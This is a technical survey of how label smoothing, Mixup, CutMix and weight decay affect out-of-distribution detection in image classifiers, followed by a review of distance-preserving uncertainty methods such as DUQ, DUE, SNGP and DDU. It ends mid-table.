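Most training recipes for image classifiers include regularisers to raise accuracy. Some researchers have found that two of these, label smoothing and Mixup, make unfamiliar inputs harder to detect. Both soften the training labels, so a network may become less confident about familiar images, which makes them harder to tell apart from unfamiliar ones. In other experiments, the same techniques did no harm or even greatly improved detection, so the effect depends heavily on the details of the set-up.

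### The four techniques

With the constants absorbed into $\lambda$, the loss with weight decay is

$$\hat{L} = L + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i w_i^2$$

The penalty's gradient with respect to a weight is $\lambda$ times that weight, so a step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ becomes

$$w_i \leftarrow (1-\eta\lambda)\,w_i - \eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_i}$$

Each step therefore shrinks every weight by a small fraction before applying the ordinary update. With $\eta = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 0.0001$, the fraction is one in 100,000. A weight that had no effect on the loss would shrink to about 37% of its initial value after 100,000 steps, so only weights that keep reducing the loss stay large.

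Label smoothing leaves the weights alone and changes the target. If $q$ is the usual label, $u$ the uniform distribution over $K$ classes and $\alpha$ the smoothing strength, the new target is

$$q' = (1-\alpha)\,q + \alpha u$$

The targets of 0.91 and 0.01 from the earlier ten-class example determine how far apart the logits should be. The ratio of the correct class's softmax probability to that of any other class is $\exp(z_c - z_k)$, where $c$ is the correct class and $k$ is the other. The ideal ratio is 0.91/0.01 = 91, so the ideal gap is $\ln 91$, or about 4.5.

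With an ordinary label, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, so there is no ideal gap. Widening the gap from 4.5 to 10 lowers the ordinary loss from 0.094 to 0.0004 but raises the smoothed loss from 0.50 to 0.90. Label smoothing therefore penalises a network for being too confident, even when it is right.

For each blend, Mixup draws a mixing ratio $r$ between 0 and 1:

$$\bar{x} = r\,x_i + (1-r)\,x_j \qquad \bar{y} = r\,y_i + (1-r)\,y_j$$

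At $r = 0.7$, a dog image and a cat image are blended into one image labelled 70% dog and 30% cat. The ratio $r$ is drawn from a Beta$(b, b)$ distribution. A small $b$ gives ratios near 0 or 1, so one image dominates, while a large $b$ gives ratios near one half.

*On Mixup Regularization* (2020) shows that Mixup implicitly performs label smoothing. In the simple case where $r$ is fixed and all classes are equally common, averaging one image's mixed label over all possible partners gives $r\,y_i + (1-r)\,u$, which is the label-smoothing formula with $\alpha = 1-r$.

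CutMix, the method of Yun, Han and colleagues (2019), in *CutMix*, mixes the labels in the same way but keeps the images sharp. A mask $M$ of ones and zeros selects which pixels come from which image:

$$\tilde{x} = M \odot x_A + (1-M)\odot x_B \qquad \tilde{y} = r\,y_A + (1-r)\,y_B$$

The symbol $\odot$ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The pasted rectangle measures $\sqrt{1-r}$ times the image's width and height, so it covers a fraction $1-r$ of the area. At $r = 0.75$, a 32-by-32 picture of a dog gets a 16-by-16 patch of cat and the label 75% dog, 25% cat. Yun and colleagues wanted the network to recognise objects from partial views, and they argue that Mixup's blends look unnatural and confuse the network. They also report that CutMix reduces overconfidence and improves OOD detection.

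### Why lower confidence alone does no harm

AUROC and FPR95 depend only on how a detector ranks the inputs, so label smoothing need not harm detection just because it lowers the high ID confidence that many detectors rely on. If smoothing changed every top-class probability $p$ to $0.9p + 0.01$, as the label formula suggests, the ranking would stay the same. A strict ceiling on confidence could create ties by giving many inputs exactly the same score, but real networks' outputs scatter around their targets.

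Detection gets worse only if confidence shrinks unevenly across inputs. If an ID image's confidence falls from 0.99 to 0.90 while an OOD image's stays at 0.95, the OOD image now scores higher. An explanation of how label smoothing harms detection therefore has to account for why ID inputs lose more confidence than OOD inputs.

In *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*, Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024) found uneven shrinkage in a related task, selective classification. Every input in this task belongs to a trained class, and the system tries to reject the inputs it would misclassify. They accept that softened targets alone preserve the ranking, but only for a network that fits all the data equally well, and real networks fit some images better than others.

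Their explanation comes from the gradients. Let $t_k$ be the true probability that an image belongs to class $k$, and $p_k$ the network's estimate. The gradient of the ordinary loss with respect to the logit $z_k$ is $p_k - t_k$. With label smoothing it is $p_k - (1-\alpha)t_k - \alpha/K$. Subtracting the first from the second leaves

$$\alpha\left(t_k - \frac{1}{K}\right)$$

Training moves against the gradient, so a positive value pushes the logit down. For the largest logit, $t_k$ is the probability that the network's prediction is correct, so the network loses more confidence on predictions that are more likely to be correct. With ten classes and a strength of 0.1, the extra push is 0.085 for a prediction with a 95% chance of being correct and 0.02 for one with a 30% chance.

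To test this, Xia and colleagues trained networks that differed only in smoothing strength, both to classify ImageNet images and to classify every pixel in street scenes. Stronger smoothing made selective classification worse, even where it improved accuracy. When they allowed only 1% error among the accepted ImageNet images, every smoothed network had to reject nearly all the images.

One of their experiments comes close to OOD detection. They gave a network trained only on photographs a mix of 40,000 ImageNet photographs and 50,889 sketches of the same classes, and accepted the 10% of images with the highest MSP.

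| Smoothing strength | Photographs accepted | Sketches accepted | Error rate on accepted sketches |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7,940 | 1,148 | 6.4% |
| 0.1 | 7,422 | 1,666 | 17.8% |
| 0.2 | 6,808 | 2,280 | 24.1% |
| 0.3 | 6,726 | 2,362 | 27.4% |

The sketches' share of the accepted images rose from 13% to 26%, so smoothing moved unfamiliar-looking images up the ranking. A uniform reduction in confidence could not have done this. But the sketches show classes the model was trained on, so this is a covariate shift, and the result might not carry over to new classes.

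The theory also has a gap, because the extra push acts on training images and OOD images never appear in training. Label smoothing can affect their logits only through the weights they share with familiar images. If an OOD image activates fewer of the features that training has suppressed, the model's confidence may fall less than it does on familiar images, and detection would suffer. This is plausible, but Xia and colleagues didn't test it, and they leave other kinds of rejection to future work.

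One remedy for selective classification needs no retraining. It replaces the maximum softmax probability (MSP) with the largest logit divided by the length of the logit vector. In networks trained with label smoothing, wrong predictions tend to have larger top logits than correct ones with the same MSP, and the division lowers their score. This recovered much of the lost performance, but it hardly changed the performance of networks trained with ordinary labels. Label smoothing had therefore damaged the ranking by MSP, but the logits still contained the information needed to repair it.

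### Label smoothing as outlier training on the wrong images

In *Soft Labeling Affects Out-of-Distribution Detection of Deep Neural Networks*, Lee and Cheon (2020) trained medium-sized networks on SVHN, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with different strengths of label smoothing, then tested each network's OOD detection on five OOD datasets. Smoothing worsened detection at every strength, and stronger smoothing worsened it more. On SVHN and CIFAR-10, AUROC dropped sharply once smoothing passed the strength that gave the best calibration (the closest match between confidence and accuracy).

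Their explanation compares label smoothing with Outlier Exposure. With $H$ for cross-entropy, the two losses are

$$\text{Outlier Exposure:}\quad H(q,\,p_{\text{ID}}) + \lambda\, H(u,\,p_{\text{OOD}})$$

$$\text{Label smoothing:}\quad (1-\alpha)\,H(q,\,p_{\text{ID}}) + \alpha\, H(u,\,p_{\text{ID}})$$

Outlier Exposure and label smoothing both contain a term that pulls outputs towards the uniform distribution, but Outlier Exposure applies it to outliers and label smoothing applies it to the training images. Lee and Cheon conclude that label smoothing treats in-distribution images like outliers, which makes the two harder to tell apart.

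This explains why confidence falls on familiar images, but not why it should fall less on OOD ones. If the pull towards uniform outputs applied fully to OOD images too, familiar images could still rank above them in confidence. The uneven suppression that Xia and colleagues describe might explain the difference, although they demonstrated it on a different task.

Lee and Cheon also compare label smoothing with knowledge distillation, in which a "student" network learns partly from the output probabilities of a "teacher". Label smoothing is equivalent to learning from a teacher that gives every class the same probability for every image. Such a teacher cannot distinguish anything, so Lee and Cheon expected its student to be a poor detector and wondered whether a better teacher would produce a better detector.

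They fine-tuned a teacher with Outlier Exposure, using Tiny ImageNet (a reduced version of ImageNet) as the outliers. The students then trained only on ID images, with the teacher's probabilities mixed into the labels. AUROC, in per cent:

| OOD set | Teacher | Student, same design | Student, smaller network |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 84.3 | 91.0 | 93.3 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 95.2 | 96.0 | 96.6 |
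| SVHN | 94.2 | 94.5 | 94.2 |
| LSUN | 99.99 | 99.94 | 99.94 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 99.99 | 99.78 | 99.83 |

The students matched or nearly matched their teacher on every set without seeing an outlier, and on MNIST they did clearly better. Accuracy did not suffer either. On CIFAR-100, Outlier Exposure lowered it from 76.6% to 75.6%, while the student reached 76.8%. A model can therefore train on softened targets and still detect outliers well, and the harm seems to come from spreading the probability evenly over the wrong classes. The method still needs a teacher that has trained on outliers, and Lee and Cheon do not settle how to find good soft labels without one.

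### Mixup and CutMix in opposite directions

The claim that label smoothing always harms detection conflicts with an earlier experiment. *An Empirical Evaluation on Robustness and Uncertainty of Regularization Methods* (Chun, Oh and colleagues, 2019) trained a large network on CIFAR-100 with many combinations of regularisers and used MSP for detection. The table shows error rates in per cent, with detection error averaged over seven OOD sets at the best threshold for each network.

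| Training | Classification | Corrupted images | Calibration | OOD detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 16.45 | 45.11 | 8.00 | 18.05 |
| Label smoothing | 16.73 | 46.50 | 2.51 | 17.59 |
| Mixup | 15.63 | 42.81 | 7.89 | 39.09 |
| Mixup + label smoothing | 15.91 | 42.20 | 15.20 | 28.56 |
| CutMix | 14.23 | 49.83 | 4.92 | 10.95 |
| CutMix + label smoothing | 15.55 | 51.01 | 7.91 | 13.56 |

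Label smoothing alone greatly improved calibration but barely changed detection, as one would expect from a roughly uniform drop in confidence. Adding it to Mixup doubled the calibration error, because the network's confidence became too low, but cut the detection error by more than ten points.

Chun and colleagues compared eight such pairs of networks, with and without smoothing, and detection improved in six. The largest gain was with Cutout, which blanks out a square of each training image, where smoothing lowered the detection error from 28.73% to 17.92%. Detection did not improve with CutMix or with ShakeDrop, which adds random noise inside the network during training. With ShakeDrop, smoothing raised the error from 19.76% to 25.59%.

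Several differences could explain why Lee and Cheon found only harm. The two studies used different networks, OOD sets and metrics. Detection error measures performance at a single threshold, whereas AUROC covers all thresholds. Lee and Cheon also saw their sharpest drops on SVHN and CIFAR-10, while Chun and colleagues tested only CIFAR-100. On this evidence, label smoothing can harm a confidence-based detector but does not always do so.

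Mixup's failure in the table is much larger, and the two random-noise sets among the seven OOD sets cannot fully explain it. A useless detector has an error of 50% if both kinds of mistake count equally. Even if Mixup's error were 50% on both noise sets, its average on the five photographic sets would still be about 35%. The baseline's average on those five cannot exceed 25%, so Mixup must have made detection worse on photographs too.

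CutMix's improvement is less certain because, by the same arithmetic, all of it could have come from the noise sets. Adding ShakeDrop to CutMix improved classification slightly but raised the detection error from 10.95% to 19.82%, worse than the baseline. The same six people wrote this comparison and the CutMix paper. Hendrycks and colleagues later found that CutMix slightly lowered AUROC on ImageNet.

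Methods that improved robustness to corruption made detection worse. Compared with the baseline, Mixup made the network more robust but much worse at detection, while CutMix made it less robust but better at detection. Training on images with added Gaussian noise also reduced corruption error, to 42.01%, but raised detection error to 25.16%.

The experiment also counts against the broadest form of the view, that regularisers in general harm detection. Chun and colleagues included random cropping and flipping in the baseline because they are standard augmentations. Without them, detection error rose from 18.05% to 26.91% and classification error from 16.45% to 21.83%.

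### RegMixup and the cause of Mixup's failure

Not everyone found Mixup harmful. *On Mixup Training* (2019) found that it made networks trained on STL-10, a set of everyday photographs, noticeably less confident on unseen classes and random noise. On noise, the confidence scores were almost perfectly separable. The paper attributes this to Mixup's softened labels, which it says reduce overconfidence away from the training data. But lower confidence on unfamiliar images helps detection only if confidence on familiar images falls by less.

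In *RegMixup*, Pinto, Yang and colleagues (2022) dispute that finding and argue that Mixup lowers confidence everywhere. They measure uncertainty by the entropy of the output, $-\sum_k p_k \log p_k$, which is zero when one class gets all the probability and highest when all classes get equal probability. In their experiments, Mixup raised this entropy for almost every input.

They trace this to the choice of mixing ratio. Ratios near one half produce images very unlike the test images, so tuning for accuracy usually leads to a small $b$ of about 0.2. Most training images are then almost entirely one photograph, with a faint trace of another and a slightly softened label. Because the ratio is almost never exactly 0 or 1, training almost never includes a clean image with a full label, and the network learns to make less confident predictions on images that are practically clean.

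RegMixup restores the clean images. It keeps the ordinary loss and adds the Mixup loss as a penalty with weight $\eta$ (here not a learning rate):

$$\hat{L} = H(y_i,\,p(x_i)) + \eta\,H(\bar{y}_i,\,p(\bar{x}_i))$$

Pinto and colleagues use $\eta = 1$. Since the clean images now preserve accuracy, tuning leads to a much larger $b$, 10 or 20, and most mixtures are close to half and half. The network must then be confident about clean photographs and split its probability between two classes for heavy blends, which look rather like OOD inputs.

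To check this, they took 1,000 pairs of CIFAR-10 images from different classes and blended each pair at 20 ratios. An ordinary network had low entropy at every ratio, and a Mixup network had raised entropy at almost every ratio. The RegMixup network had low entropy near the two original images and high entropy in between, which Pinto and colleagues call an "entropy barrier". The results for a large network trained on CIFAR-10, in per cent, fit this account:

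| Training | Accuracy | Accuracy, corrupted images | AUROC, CIFAR-100 | AUROC, SVHN | AUROC, Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 96.1 | 76.6 | 88.6 | 96.0 | 86.4 |
| Mixup | 97.0 | 81.7 | 83.2 | 87.5 | 84.0 |
| RegMixup | 97.5 | 83.1 | 89.6 | 96.7 | 90.2 |

Across two network designs and two training sets, Mixup lowered AUROC relative to standard training in 11 of 12 comparisons, while RegMixup raised it in all 12. Training on the same blended images and labels can therefore harm or help detection, depending on whether the network is also trained on clean images.

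Mixup must have raised entropy more for ID images than for OOD images, because a uniform rise would preserve the ranking and so could not fully explain the worse detection. The blending experiment doesn't measure this difference, since all its images come from CIFAR-10. Mixup may have this uneven effect because an ordinary network is already somewhat unsure about many OOD images, so softened labels mainly affect the ID images, about which it had been almost certain.

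RegMixup's gains are also smallest on the OOD sets closest to the training data. For one network design trained on CIFAR-100, AUROC rose from 79.7% to 89.3% on SVHN but only from 81.1% to 81.3% on CIFAR-10. Training on half-and-half blends of images may help a network detect strange images more than it helps with ordinary photographs of new objects.

### ImageNet-O

ImageNet-O is a harder test, made up of images from outside ImageNet's thousand classes that reliably lead classifiers to make confident mistakes. Jeong, Cha and colleagues (2023), in *Observations on K-image Expansion of Image-Mixing Augmentation*, used it to test ResNet-50 networks trained with different ways of mixing images. The network trained without mixing had the largest area under the precision-recall curve, another measure for which higher is better. It scored 16.96%, compared with 16.30% for Mixup and 15.85% for CutMix.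 Extending the two methods to mix more than two images narrowed the gap, raising Mixup to 16.87% and CutMix to 16.73%.

Jeong and colleagues conclude that all the augmentations make networks highly overconfident on OOD images. The differences are too small to support such a strong claim. Barely one point separates the best network from the worst, and the unaugmented network also did poorly.

Pinto and colleagues used the same OOD set and network design, and found AUROCs of 56.0% for standard training, 55.5% for Mixup and 57.1% for RegMixup. In both studies, Mixup was slightly worse than standard training, but every network performed close to chance. The ImageNet-O results mostly show that these training methods do not solve the hard cases, and are little help in judging which method is better.

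### Label smoothing with a nearest-neighbour score

The case against label smoothing is based mostly on scores computed from the output probabilities. Label smoothing also changes the features, and Bahri, Jiang and colleagues (2021) argue in *Label Smoothed Embedding Hypothesis for Out-of-Distribution Detection* that this change helps a detector that measures distance.

They start from an earlier finding that label smoothing pulls the features of each class into a tight cluster. At each of several layers of the network, they find the distance from the test image's features to those of the nearest training example, then divide it by the average such distance for training images. The score is the average of these ratios over the layers, and a high score means that the image is probably OOD.

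Label smoothing shrinks these distances for all images, but Bahri and colleagues observed that it shrinks ID distances more. Shrinking them all by the same factor would leave the ranking unchanged. Suppose the nearest training example is at distance 2 for an ID image and 4 for an OOD image. If smoothing halves the first distance and reduces the second by a quarter, they become 1 and 3, so the OOD image is three times as far away instead of twice. Bahri and colleagues also prove that the ratio of OOD to ID distance increases when ID points contract faster, though they assume the faster contraction rather than derive it from label smoothing.

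Uneven shrinkage can therefore help detection as well as harm it. A confidence score gets worse if ID images lose more confidence than OOD images, but a distance score gets better if ID images move closer to the training data than OOD images do. One network could show both effects.

Label smoothing improved the nearest-neighbour score in most of the tests. A selection of the AUROC figures, in per cent, with MSP for comparison:

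| Trained on | OOD set | Distance, usual labels | Distance, smoothed labels | MSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 72.2 | 85.5 | 82.1 |
| SVHN | CelebA (faces) | 85.7 | 90.6 | 78.5 |
| Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | 96.9 | 99.7 | 69.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 57.3 | 59.8 | 63.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 38.4 | 38.1 | 72.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | Omniglot (handwritten characters) | 98.0 | 96.0 | 35.6 |

The gains are large for the networks trained on house numbers, but the CIFAR-10 results are less encouraging. Smoothing added only 2.5 points against CIFAR-100, where plain MSP was still better, and on SVHN the distance score ranked the images in the wrong order whether or not the labels were smoothed.

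All the networks were small. The CIFAR-10 network was LeNet5, a very early design for image recognition, trained for only ten passes through the data. In the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, a nearest-neighbour score on a modern network reached 90.6% on near-OOD images for CIFAR-10, so the weak features of these small networks may provide little evidence about networks in current use.

### Distance to class means and the choice of baseline

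Rabin and colleagues used larger networks and tested all four techniques. Their score is the distance from an image's penultimate features to the nearest class mean. They built five tests, three of which split a dataset's own classes at random into known and unknown ones. The AUROC figures are averages over three runs, in per cent:

| Known classes | Unknown classes | Baseline | Weight decay | Label smoothing | Mixup | CutMix |
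|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 from CIFAR-10 | other 4 | 68 | 74 | 73 | 78 | 79 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 65 | 88 | 80 | 83 | 89 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 55 | 73 | 74 | 69 | 73 |
| 100 from Tiny ImageNet | other 100 | 53 | 69 | 68 | 63 | 69 |
| 35 aircraft families | other 35 | 65 | 66 | 57 | 68 | 61 |

On the first four tests, every technique improved detection, often by a wide margin. Even Mixup improved it by 10 to 18 points. Better accuracy alone does not explain these gains. When the known classes were CIFAR-10 and the unknown ones CIFAR-100, weight decay raised accuracy only from 93.0% to 94.8% but raised AUROC by 23 points.

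The aircraft test is different because all the classes look alike. Label smoothing lowered AUROC from 65% to 57%, and CutMix lowered it to 61%. CutMix also reduced accuracy by three points, which Rabin and colleagues suggest may be because the pasted patch can hide a distinguishing detail such as an engine. They don't explain the effect of label smoothing. Perhaps tight clusters help less when an unknown aircraft shares nearly all its features with a known one, since the network may place both in the same cluster.

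The size of the gains depends on an unusual baseline, trained without weight decay, label smoothing, Mixup or CutMix and with only light augmentation (flips, crops and colour changes). Its AUROC of 65% on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 is very low for a modern network. Pinto and colleagues' standard network reached 88.6% on the same pair, though with an entropy score. Weight decay therefore raised Rabin and colleagues' baseline to a level that other researchers start from.

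Weight decay is a fairer reference point because it is so common. Label smoothing did worse than weight decay on four of the five tests, including by eight points on CIFAR-10 and nine on aircraft. It did better only on CIFAR-100, by one point. Mixup did worse than weight decay on three tests and better on two. But each network used only one of the four techniques, so the experiment didn't test the effect of adding label smoothing or Mixup to a network that already has weight decay, which is the choice most practitioners face.

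## The view that features must preserve distances between inputs

Some researchers think that classifiers miss unfamiliar inputs because they discard too much information. Training rewards a network only for keeping what separates its classes, so the network may discard the only sign that an input is unfamiliar. These researchers propose constraining the network so that different inputs have different features. This is in tension with the argument from spurious cues, according to which a network should ignore the sand behind a camel. On the distance-preserving view, the features should still record the background, even though the classifier doesn't need it, because the background may be what shows that an image is unfamiliar.

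### Feature collapse

Researchers often illustrate the problem with "two moons", an artificial dataset of points on a plane that form two interlocking crescents, one per class. A good detector should be confident on the crescents and unsure everywhere else. In *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty*, van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2021) compared three models on this dataset. A network with an ordinary softmax output was confident everywhere except along the boundary between the classes. A model with a distance-based output was also confident far from the data, because its features came from an ordinary network. The third model also had a distance-based output, but its features had to preserve distances between inputs. It was confident only on the crescents.

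A simpler case shows why a distance-based output isn't enough. Suppose one class clusters around the point (−2, 0) and the other around (2, 0). A network that keeps only the horizontal coordinate can classify both perfectly. But it gives a point at (2, 50) the same feature value as the centre of the second class, so no score computed from that feature can tell the two points apart. When van Amersfoort and colleagues trained an unconstrained network on two such clusters, it mapped the whole plane onto a single line, and a point from an empty region landed on top of the training data.

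Accuracy does not show whether a network's features have collapsed. In *Latent Discriminant Deterministic Uncertainty*, Franchi, Yu and colleagues (2022) trained two small networks on the two moons dataset. Both reached about 99% accuracy, but a plot of their features showed signs of collapse in only one.

### The bi-Lipschitz constraint

To prevent collapse, features need sensitivity, which means that they change when the input changes. They also need smoothness, so that a trivial change to a familiar image doesn't move its features far away. In *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021) state both requirements as a bi-Lipschitz constraint, which must hold for every pair of inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$:

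$$K_L\, d_I(x_1, x_2) \;\le\; d_F(f(x_1), f(x_2)) \;\le\; K_U\, d_I(x_1, x_2)$$

Here $d_I$ measures distance between inputs and $d_F$ measures distance between features. With $K_L = 0.5$ and $K_U = 2$, two images at distance 10 must have features between 5 and 20 apart. The lower limit rules out collapse, where both images would have the same features, and the upper limit enforces smoothness.

The constraint applies to the features and doesn't supply a detection score. Even if the features record that a point lies at height 50, a softmax layer that uses only the horizontal coordinate will still classify it with high confidence. These methods therefore pair the constraint with an output that depends on distance from the training data. *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (2022) argues that this distance should count as much as distance from the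 decision boundary, which softmax confidence mostly reflects.

### The two-sided gradient penalty

One way to impose the constraint is to penalise the network's gradients, as *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network* (2020) does. Its method, DUQ (Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification), keeps a running average of each class's features, called a centroid. Each class's output is highest when an input's features are at that class's centroid, and it decays exponentially with distance. DUQ predicts the class with the nearest centroid and treats an input far from every centroid as unfamiliar.

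DUQ also adds a penalty to the loss:

$$\lambda \big( \lVert J(x) \rVert_F - 1 \big)^2$$

$J(x)$ is the Jacobian, a table of how fast each output changes with each input value, and $\lVert J \rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The penalty is two-sided, so it rises when this number is above or below 1. A one-sided penalty, which acts only above 1, would allow outputs that don't depend on the input. On two moons, DUQ worked significantly worse with a one-sided penalty or none. The density-smoothing regulariser described earlier pushes a gradient towards zero, which the lower side of this penalty is meant to prevent.

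The penalty makes collapse less likely but does not rule it out, and van Amersfoort and colleagues call it a soft constraint. The function $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$ discards the vertical coordinate, as in the collapsed example, but its Jacobian is $(1, 0)$, which has length 1, so the penalty is zero. This happens because the penalty controls the total size of the response, not the response in each direction. Training also applies the penalty only at the training points.

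DUQ's gradient penalty also slows training, because training has to differentiate a gradient. In *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty*, Postels, Segu and colleagues (2022) measured 3.7 milliseconds of training time per image for DUQ, against 1.1 for an ordinary network. DUQ can also fail on larger tasks. *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network* (2022) reports that it didn't reach reasonable quality with a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 or ImageNet, and attributes this to the gradient penalty. Postels and colleagues had the same trouble on CIFAR-100 but attribute it to the centroids, which become noisy when there are 100 classes with few images each. DUQ is still used as a baseline, and the software library *probly* (2026) includes it with a penalty weight of 0.5.

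### Spectral normalisation

Most later methods limit the weights instead. A layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix $W$, and the spectral norm $\sigma(W)$ is the largest factor by which $W$ can stretch any vector. Computing it exactly at every training step would be slow, so implementations estimate it by power iteration:

1. Start with a random vector $v$ of length one.
2. Compute $Wv$ and rescale it to length one to get $u$.
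3. Compute $W^\top u$. Its length is the current estimate of $\sigma(W)$.
4. Rescale $W^\top u$ to length one, use it as the new $v$ and go back to step 2.

Each round multiplies the component of $v$ in every singular direction by the square of that direction's stretch factor, so the most stretched direction soon dominates. For example, if a matrix stretches the horizontal direction by 3 and leaves the vertical unchanged, starting from $v = (0.6, 0.8)$ gives an estimate of 2.77 after one round and 2.997 after two. During training, one round per step is usually enough, because the weights change little between steps and each round can start from the previous vector.

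If the estimate exceeds a chosen coefficient $c$, the algorithm multiplies all the weights in the layer by $c/\sigma(W)$. With $\sigma(W) = 3$ and $c = 0.9$, every weight shrinks to 30% of its value. *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (2020), which introduced the SNGP method, applies this step after every weight update.

SNGP then replaces the softmax layer with a Gaussian process, a model that predicts from similarity to known examples and gives higher uncertainty farther from them. An exact Gaussian process is too slow for large datasets, so SNGP uses an approximation. Van Amersfoort and colleagues point out that the approximation's uncertainty becomes too low as the training set grows, even in regions that contain no data. In their one-dimensional test, SNGP's uncertainty in an empty region was very high after training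 on 1,000 points, but after a million points it was as low there as on the data.

Their own method, DUE (Deterministic Uncertainty Estimation), avoids the problem by representing the training data with a small set of learned reference points. They also found that the usual training objective for such models encourages collapse. The objective penalises the determinant of the matrix of similarities between training examples. This determinant approaches zero as features line up or coincide, so without a constraint, the network can lower its loss by squeezing its features together.

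Mukhoti and colleagues' DDU (Deep Deterministic Uncertainty) keeps the ordinary softmax layer for classification. After training, it fits one Gaussian to the features of each class and uses the density at a new input's features as the detection score. This score is close to the Mahalanobis score of Lee and colleagues, who used one covariance matrix for all classes and didn't constrain the features.

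### What a residual block guarantees

Spectral normalisation by itself limits only stretching. A layer whose weights are all zero satisfies any cap, although it maps every input to the same point. The lower limit has to come from residual connections, which carry a block's input past its layers and add it to their output:

$$h(x) = x + g(x)$$

Suppose the layers in the branch $g$ can stretch a distance by at most a factor $c$, so that $\lVert g(x_1) - g(x_2)\rVert \le c\,\lVert x_1 - x_2\rVert$. The difference between two outputs of the block is

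$$h(x_1) - h(x_2) = (x_1 - x_2) + \big(g(x_1) - g(x_2)\big)$$

The branch can at worst oppose the first term, which removes at most $c\,\lVert x_1 - x_2\rVert$ from its length, or at most add the same amount in the same direction. Therefore

$$(1-c)\,\lVert x_1 - x_2\rVert \;\le\; \lVert h(x_1) - h(x_2)\rVert \;\le\; (1+c)\,\lVert x_1 - x_2\rVert$$

If $c$ is below 1, the lower limit is positive, and the block can't map two different inputs to the same point.

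The limits for each block multiply across the network. A ResNet-18 has eight blocks, so with $c = 0.9$ the network may shrink a distance by a factor of $0.1^8 = 10^{-8}$ or stretch it by $1.9^8 \approx 170$, and the guarantee rules out almost nothing. A real network is unlikely to reach either extreme, because every block would have to shrink or stretch the distance between the same two inputs as much as possible. A tight guarantee requires a much smaller coefficient. With $c = 0.1$, distances stay between 43% and 214% of the original, but each block can then hardly change its input, which severely limits what the network can learn.

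### The coefficients used in practice

The networks in these experiments have much larger coefficients. Van Amersfoort and colleagues set $c = 3$ for DUE, the lowest value that didn't significantly reduce accuracy. In *Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods*, Charpentier, Zhang and Günnemann (2023) used validation to choose $c = 4$ for DUE and $c = 5$ for NatPN, which learns the density of the features during training.

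With $c = 3$, the lower limit is $1 - 3 = -2$ times the original distance, which every network satisfies because distances are never negative. Complete collapse is possible once $c$ reaches 1. For example, the branch $g(x) = -x$ does not increase any distance, but $h(x) = x - x = 0$ for every input.

The cap also applies to each layer separately, and the limits within a branch multiply. A block of DUE's network contains two convolutions and two batch-normalisation layers, which rescale the activations during training. If each layer can stretch distances by a factor of up to 3, the branch can stretch them by up to $3^4 = 81$. SNGP caps only the convolutions, and van Amersfoort and colleagues found batch-normalisation layers in ordinary trained networks that stretch distances by a factor of up to about 12.

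DUE's network reduces a CIFAR-10 image from 3,072 numbers to 640 features. Any continuous function that does this must send some different inputs to the same point, so the lower limit can't hold for all possible images. It might hold for real photographs, which occupy a small part of the space of possible inputs. Van Amersfoort and colleagues acknowledge that the downsampling steps in their network are not bi-Lipschitz and that its uncertainty estimates come without a guarantee.

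This doesn't show that these networks collapse unfamiliar images. Mukhoti and colleagues cite a separate analysis that supports the claim that spectral normalisation makes residual networks approximately bi-Lipschitz. But the derivation above can't justify the method at the coefficients people use, so the case for it depends on experiments.

### Detection results for DUE and DDU

Van Amersfoort and colleagues trained Wide ResNets on CIFAR-10 and tested how well they detected SVHN images as out-of-distribution. DUE reached an AUROC of 95.8%, compared with 93.2% for the standard network and 94.0% for both DUQ and SNGP. Averaging the predictions of five networks raised the AUROC to 96.7% but took five times the computation. DUE was slightly less accurate than the standard network (95.6% against 96.2%).

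The same paper compares earlier Gaussian-process models with and without the constraint. With the constraint, AUROC rose from 49.8% to 95.9% for one model and from 87.6% to 95.8% for another. But the unconstrained versions used VGG-19, an older design without residual connections, while the constrained versions used the Wide ResNet with spectral normalisation. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of the gain came from spectral normalisation and how much from residual connections or a better network.

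Mukhoti and colleagues used a Wide ResNet for every method. The table shows AUROC in per cent for training on CIFAR-10.

| Method | SVHN | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 94.4 | 89.4 | 88.4 |
| Energy | 94.6 | 88.9 | 88.1 |
| DUQ | 93.7 | 85.9 | 86.8 |
| SNGP | 94.0 | 91.1 | 90.0 |
| DDU | 97.9 | 91.3 | 91.1 |
| Ensemble of five | 97.7 | 92.1 | 90.1 |

DDU beats the softmax baseline by two to three and a half points and roughly matches the ensemble while using only a single network. Trained on CIFAR-100, it reached 83.1% on Tiny ImageNet, against 81.5% for softmax entropy and 83.0% for the ensemble. DUQ does worse than the softmax baseline on all three OOD sets.

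Both SNGP and DDU use spectral normalisation, but on SVHN they are almost four points apart and SNGP is no better than the baseline. Much of DDU's advantage there therefore probably comes from its density score. The table lacks a result for the same density score on a Wide ResNet without spectral normalisation. Another experiment in the DDU paper, with handwritten digits as the training set and pictures of clothing as the OOD set, does include unconstrained networks. The densities of the digits and clothing overlapped for those networks but not for a ResNet-18 with spectral normalisation. However, the unconstrained networks, LeNet and VGG-16, were again old designs without residual connections.

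### Postels and colleagues on practicality

Postels and colleagues retrained several of these methods on a ResNet-50 and got very different results for DDU. They also tested whether each score could separate correct from incorrect predictions on corrupted CIFAR-10 images. The table shows AUROC in per cent. Monte Carlo dropout, one of the baselines, averages several predictions, each made with randomly chosen units switched off.

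| Method | Detecting SVHN | Detecting CIFAR-100 | Spotting errors on corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|
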